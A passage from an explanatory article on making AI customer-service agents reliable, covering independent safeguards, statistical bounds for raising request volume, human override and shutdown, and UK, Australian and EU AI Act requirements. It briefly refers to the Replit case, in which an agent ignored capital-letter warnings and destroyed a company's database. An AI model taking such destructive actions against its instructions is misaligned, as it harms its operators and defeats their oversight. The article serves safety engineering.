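Independent safeguards are a better answer to the argument than the point that people make mistakes too. If one check misses 10% of wrong refunds and a second also misses 10%, the two together miss 1%, if their mistakes are unrelated. If both miss the same refunds, the second adds nothing. Two model graders built on the same model may well make some of the same mistakes, while a grader and a line of code that compares the refund with the item's price probably share fewer.

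In the Replit case, the warnings in capital letters worked only if the agent obeyed them, so they weren't an independent safeguard. Database permissions would have been one, because they would have worked whatever the agent did.

Better models help too. Rabanser and colleagues report far fewer rule violations from recent leading models, and severe violations were rare. But overall reliability improved much less than accuracy, and a company with a better model tends to give it more work. If the failure rate halves while volume grows tenfold, customers see five times as many failures. The improvement also gets harder to prove, because showing that the failure rate is below a limit ten times lower takes ten times as many runs without a failure.

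### Raising volume in stages

These considerations lead to a simple rule for deciding how many requests the service may handle. The average number of failures that get past the safeguards is the volume multiplied by the failure rate and by the share of failures that the safeguards miss. Since the shop doesn't know the true failure rate, it should use the upper bound:

volume × upper bound on the failure rate × share undetected ≤ tolerated number.

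The undetected share is also an estimate. The shop can bound it by planting wrong refunds and counting how many get past all the safeguards. The 3/n rule applies again, so if the safeguards catch all 150 planted errors, they probably miss at most 2% of wrong refunds.

Suppose the shop will tolerate ten undetected overpayments a month:

| Checked runs, no failures | Bound on failure rate | Planted errors, all caught | Bound on share undetected | Highest monthly volume |
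|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 15 | 20% | 5,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 15 | 20% | 50,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 150 | 2% | 500,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 150 | 2% | 5,000,000 |

The shop starts at 5,000 requests a month. It has people check random live replies and adds the checked replies to the test runs. It raises the volume when the total reaches a number it chose beforehand. Unchecked replies don't count as clean runs, because nobody knows whether they were right.

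Strengthening the safeguards can take much less work than more testing. Moving from the second row to the third takes 135 more planted errors, while moving from the third to the fourth takes 27,000 more checked runs. However, the planted errors must resemble real ones, or the bound on the share of errors that go undetected will be too low.

A failure should reduce the permitted volume. One overpayment in 3,000 checked runs raises the bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%, so the limit in the second row falls from 50,000 to about 32,000. A new model, prompt or kind of customer restarts the count.

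The rule controls only the average, so if the shop averages ten undetected overpayments a month, about one month in 20 will have more than 15. If ten is an absolute maximum, the shop should aim for an average of about six. The confidence that two 95% bounds both hold is also only about 90%. The rule can't prevent a sudden fault that affects everyone, so the shop still needs a fast way to stop the service.

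Each kind of failure needs its own limit. Suppose the shop will accept one leak of another customer's data in ten years, at 50,000 requests a month. Without safeguards, it would need about 18 million clean runs to show that the service meets this limit. With safeguards that miss at most 2% of leaks, it would need about 360,000. Giving the service access only to the current customer's records is far more practical than doing either number of runs.

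### Reliability and autonomy

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that reliability requirements rise with an agent's autonomy. A coding assistant can be useful even if it often makes mistakes, because a programmer reviews its work before using it. A customer service agent that acts alone has no one checking its work first. In their example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

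The rule for raising volume shows how much the requirement rises. If a clerk who approves each refund catches 95% of the wrong ones, 5% go undetected. If the shop removes the clerk and adds no other safeguard, all wrong refunds go undetected, which is 20 times as many. To offset this, the shop must either show that the failure rate is 20 times lower or handle a twentieth of the volume.

Rabanser and colleagues also suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from an isolated trial to live use. They warn that developers can optimise for such scores without fixing the underlying faults, and that a good score is necessary but not sufficient. After losing its database, SaaStr similarly advises companies to give agents few permissions at first and add more gradually.

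Aviation's strictest safety requirements go far beyond what testing alone can prove. Rabanser and colleagues cite a target of one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours. Proving this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without such an error, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Regulators therefore need other evidence, and they require flight-critical software to run deterministically.

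### Government guidance and the EU AI Act

Under Boban's framework, teams should test how a system behaves during long periods without supervision. Before running it at scale, they should confirm that staff can override or undo its decisions, shut it down and return to manual work. The framework proposes measuring the share of decisions that people override or reverse, and the average time a shutdown takes. A 30-minute shutdown might be acceptable at 500 requests a day, when it would affect about ten customers, but not at 100,000. The framework isn't binding. The Central Digital and Data Office's *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025) describes it as a shared baseline that departments can adapt.

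Australia's guidance is firmer in places. The Digital Transformation Agency's AI technical standard for government agencies dates from August 2025, according to GovTech Review's *DTA releases new AI technical standard* (2025). *Statement 26* requires agencies to define how they decide whether a test has passed. It notes that one run may not be enough to decide when outputs vary, and suggests repeated runs and thresholds. *Statement 27* requires agencies to test human control and to check that the system records who changed it, when, and which version was running. *Statement 28* requires them to test the reliability of outputs over an extended period. For bought-in models, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Reliability and safety* advises asking how the supplier handles versions and who is accountable if the product fails. The answers could reveal in advance whether the supplier changes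 its models without notice.

In the European Union, the AI Act will make some of this a legal duty for high-risk systems. The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires them to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The instructions for use must state the accuracy level and how the provider measured it. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and the article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as a way to achieve this. The article doesn't require identical outputs on every run, and neither it nor the British and Australian guidance sets a maximum failure rate.

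Article 15 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect for many systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force a few days earlier postponed it. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the Annex III uses. A service that refunds broken lamps probably isn't high-risk, but one that uses the same model to decide who gets credit would be.
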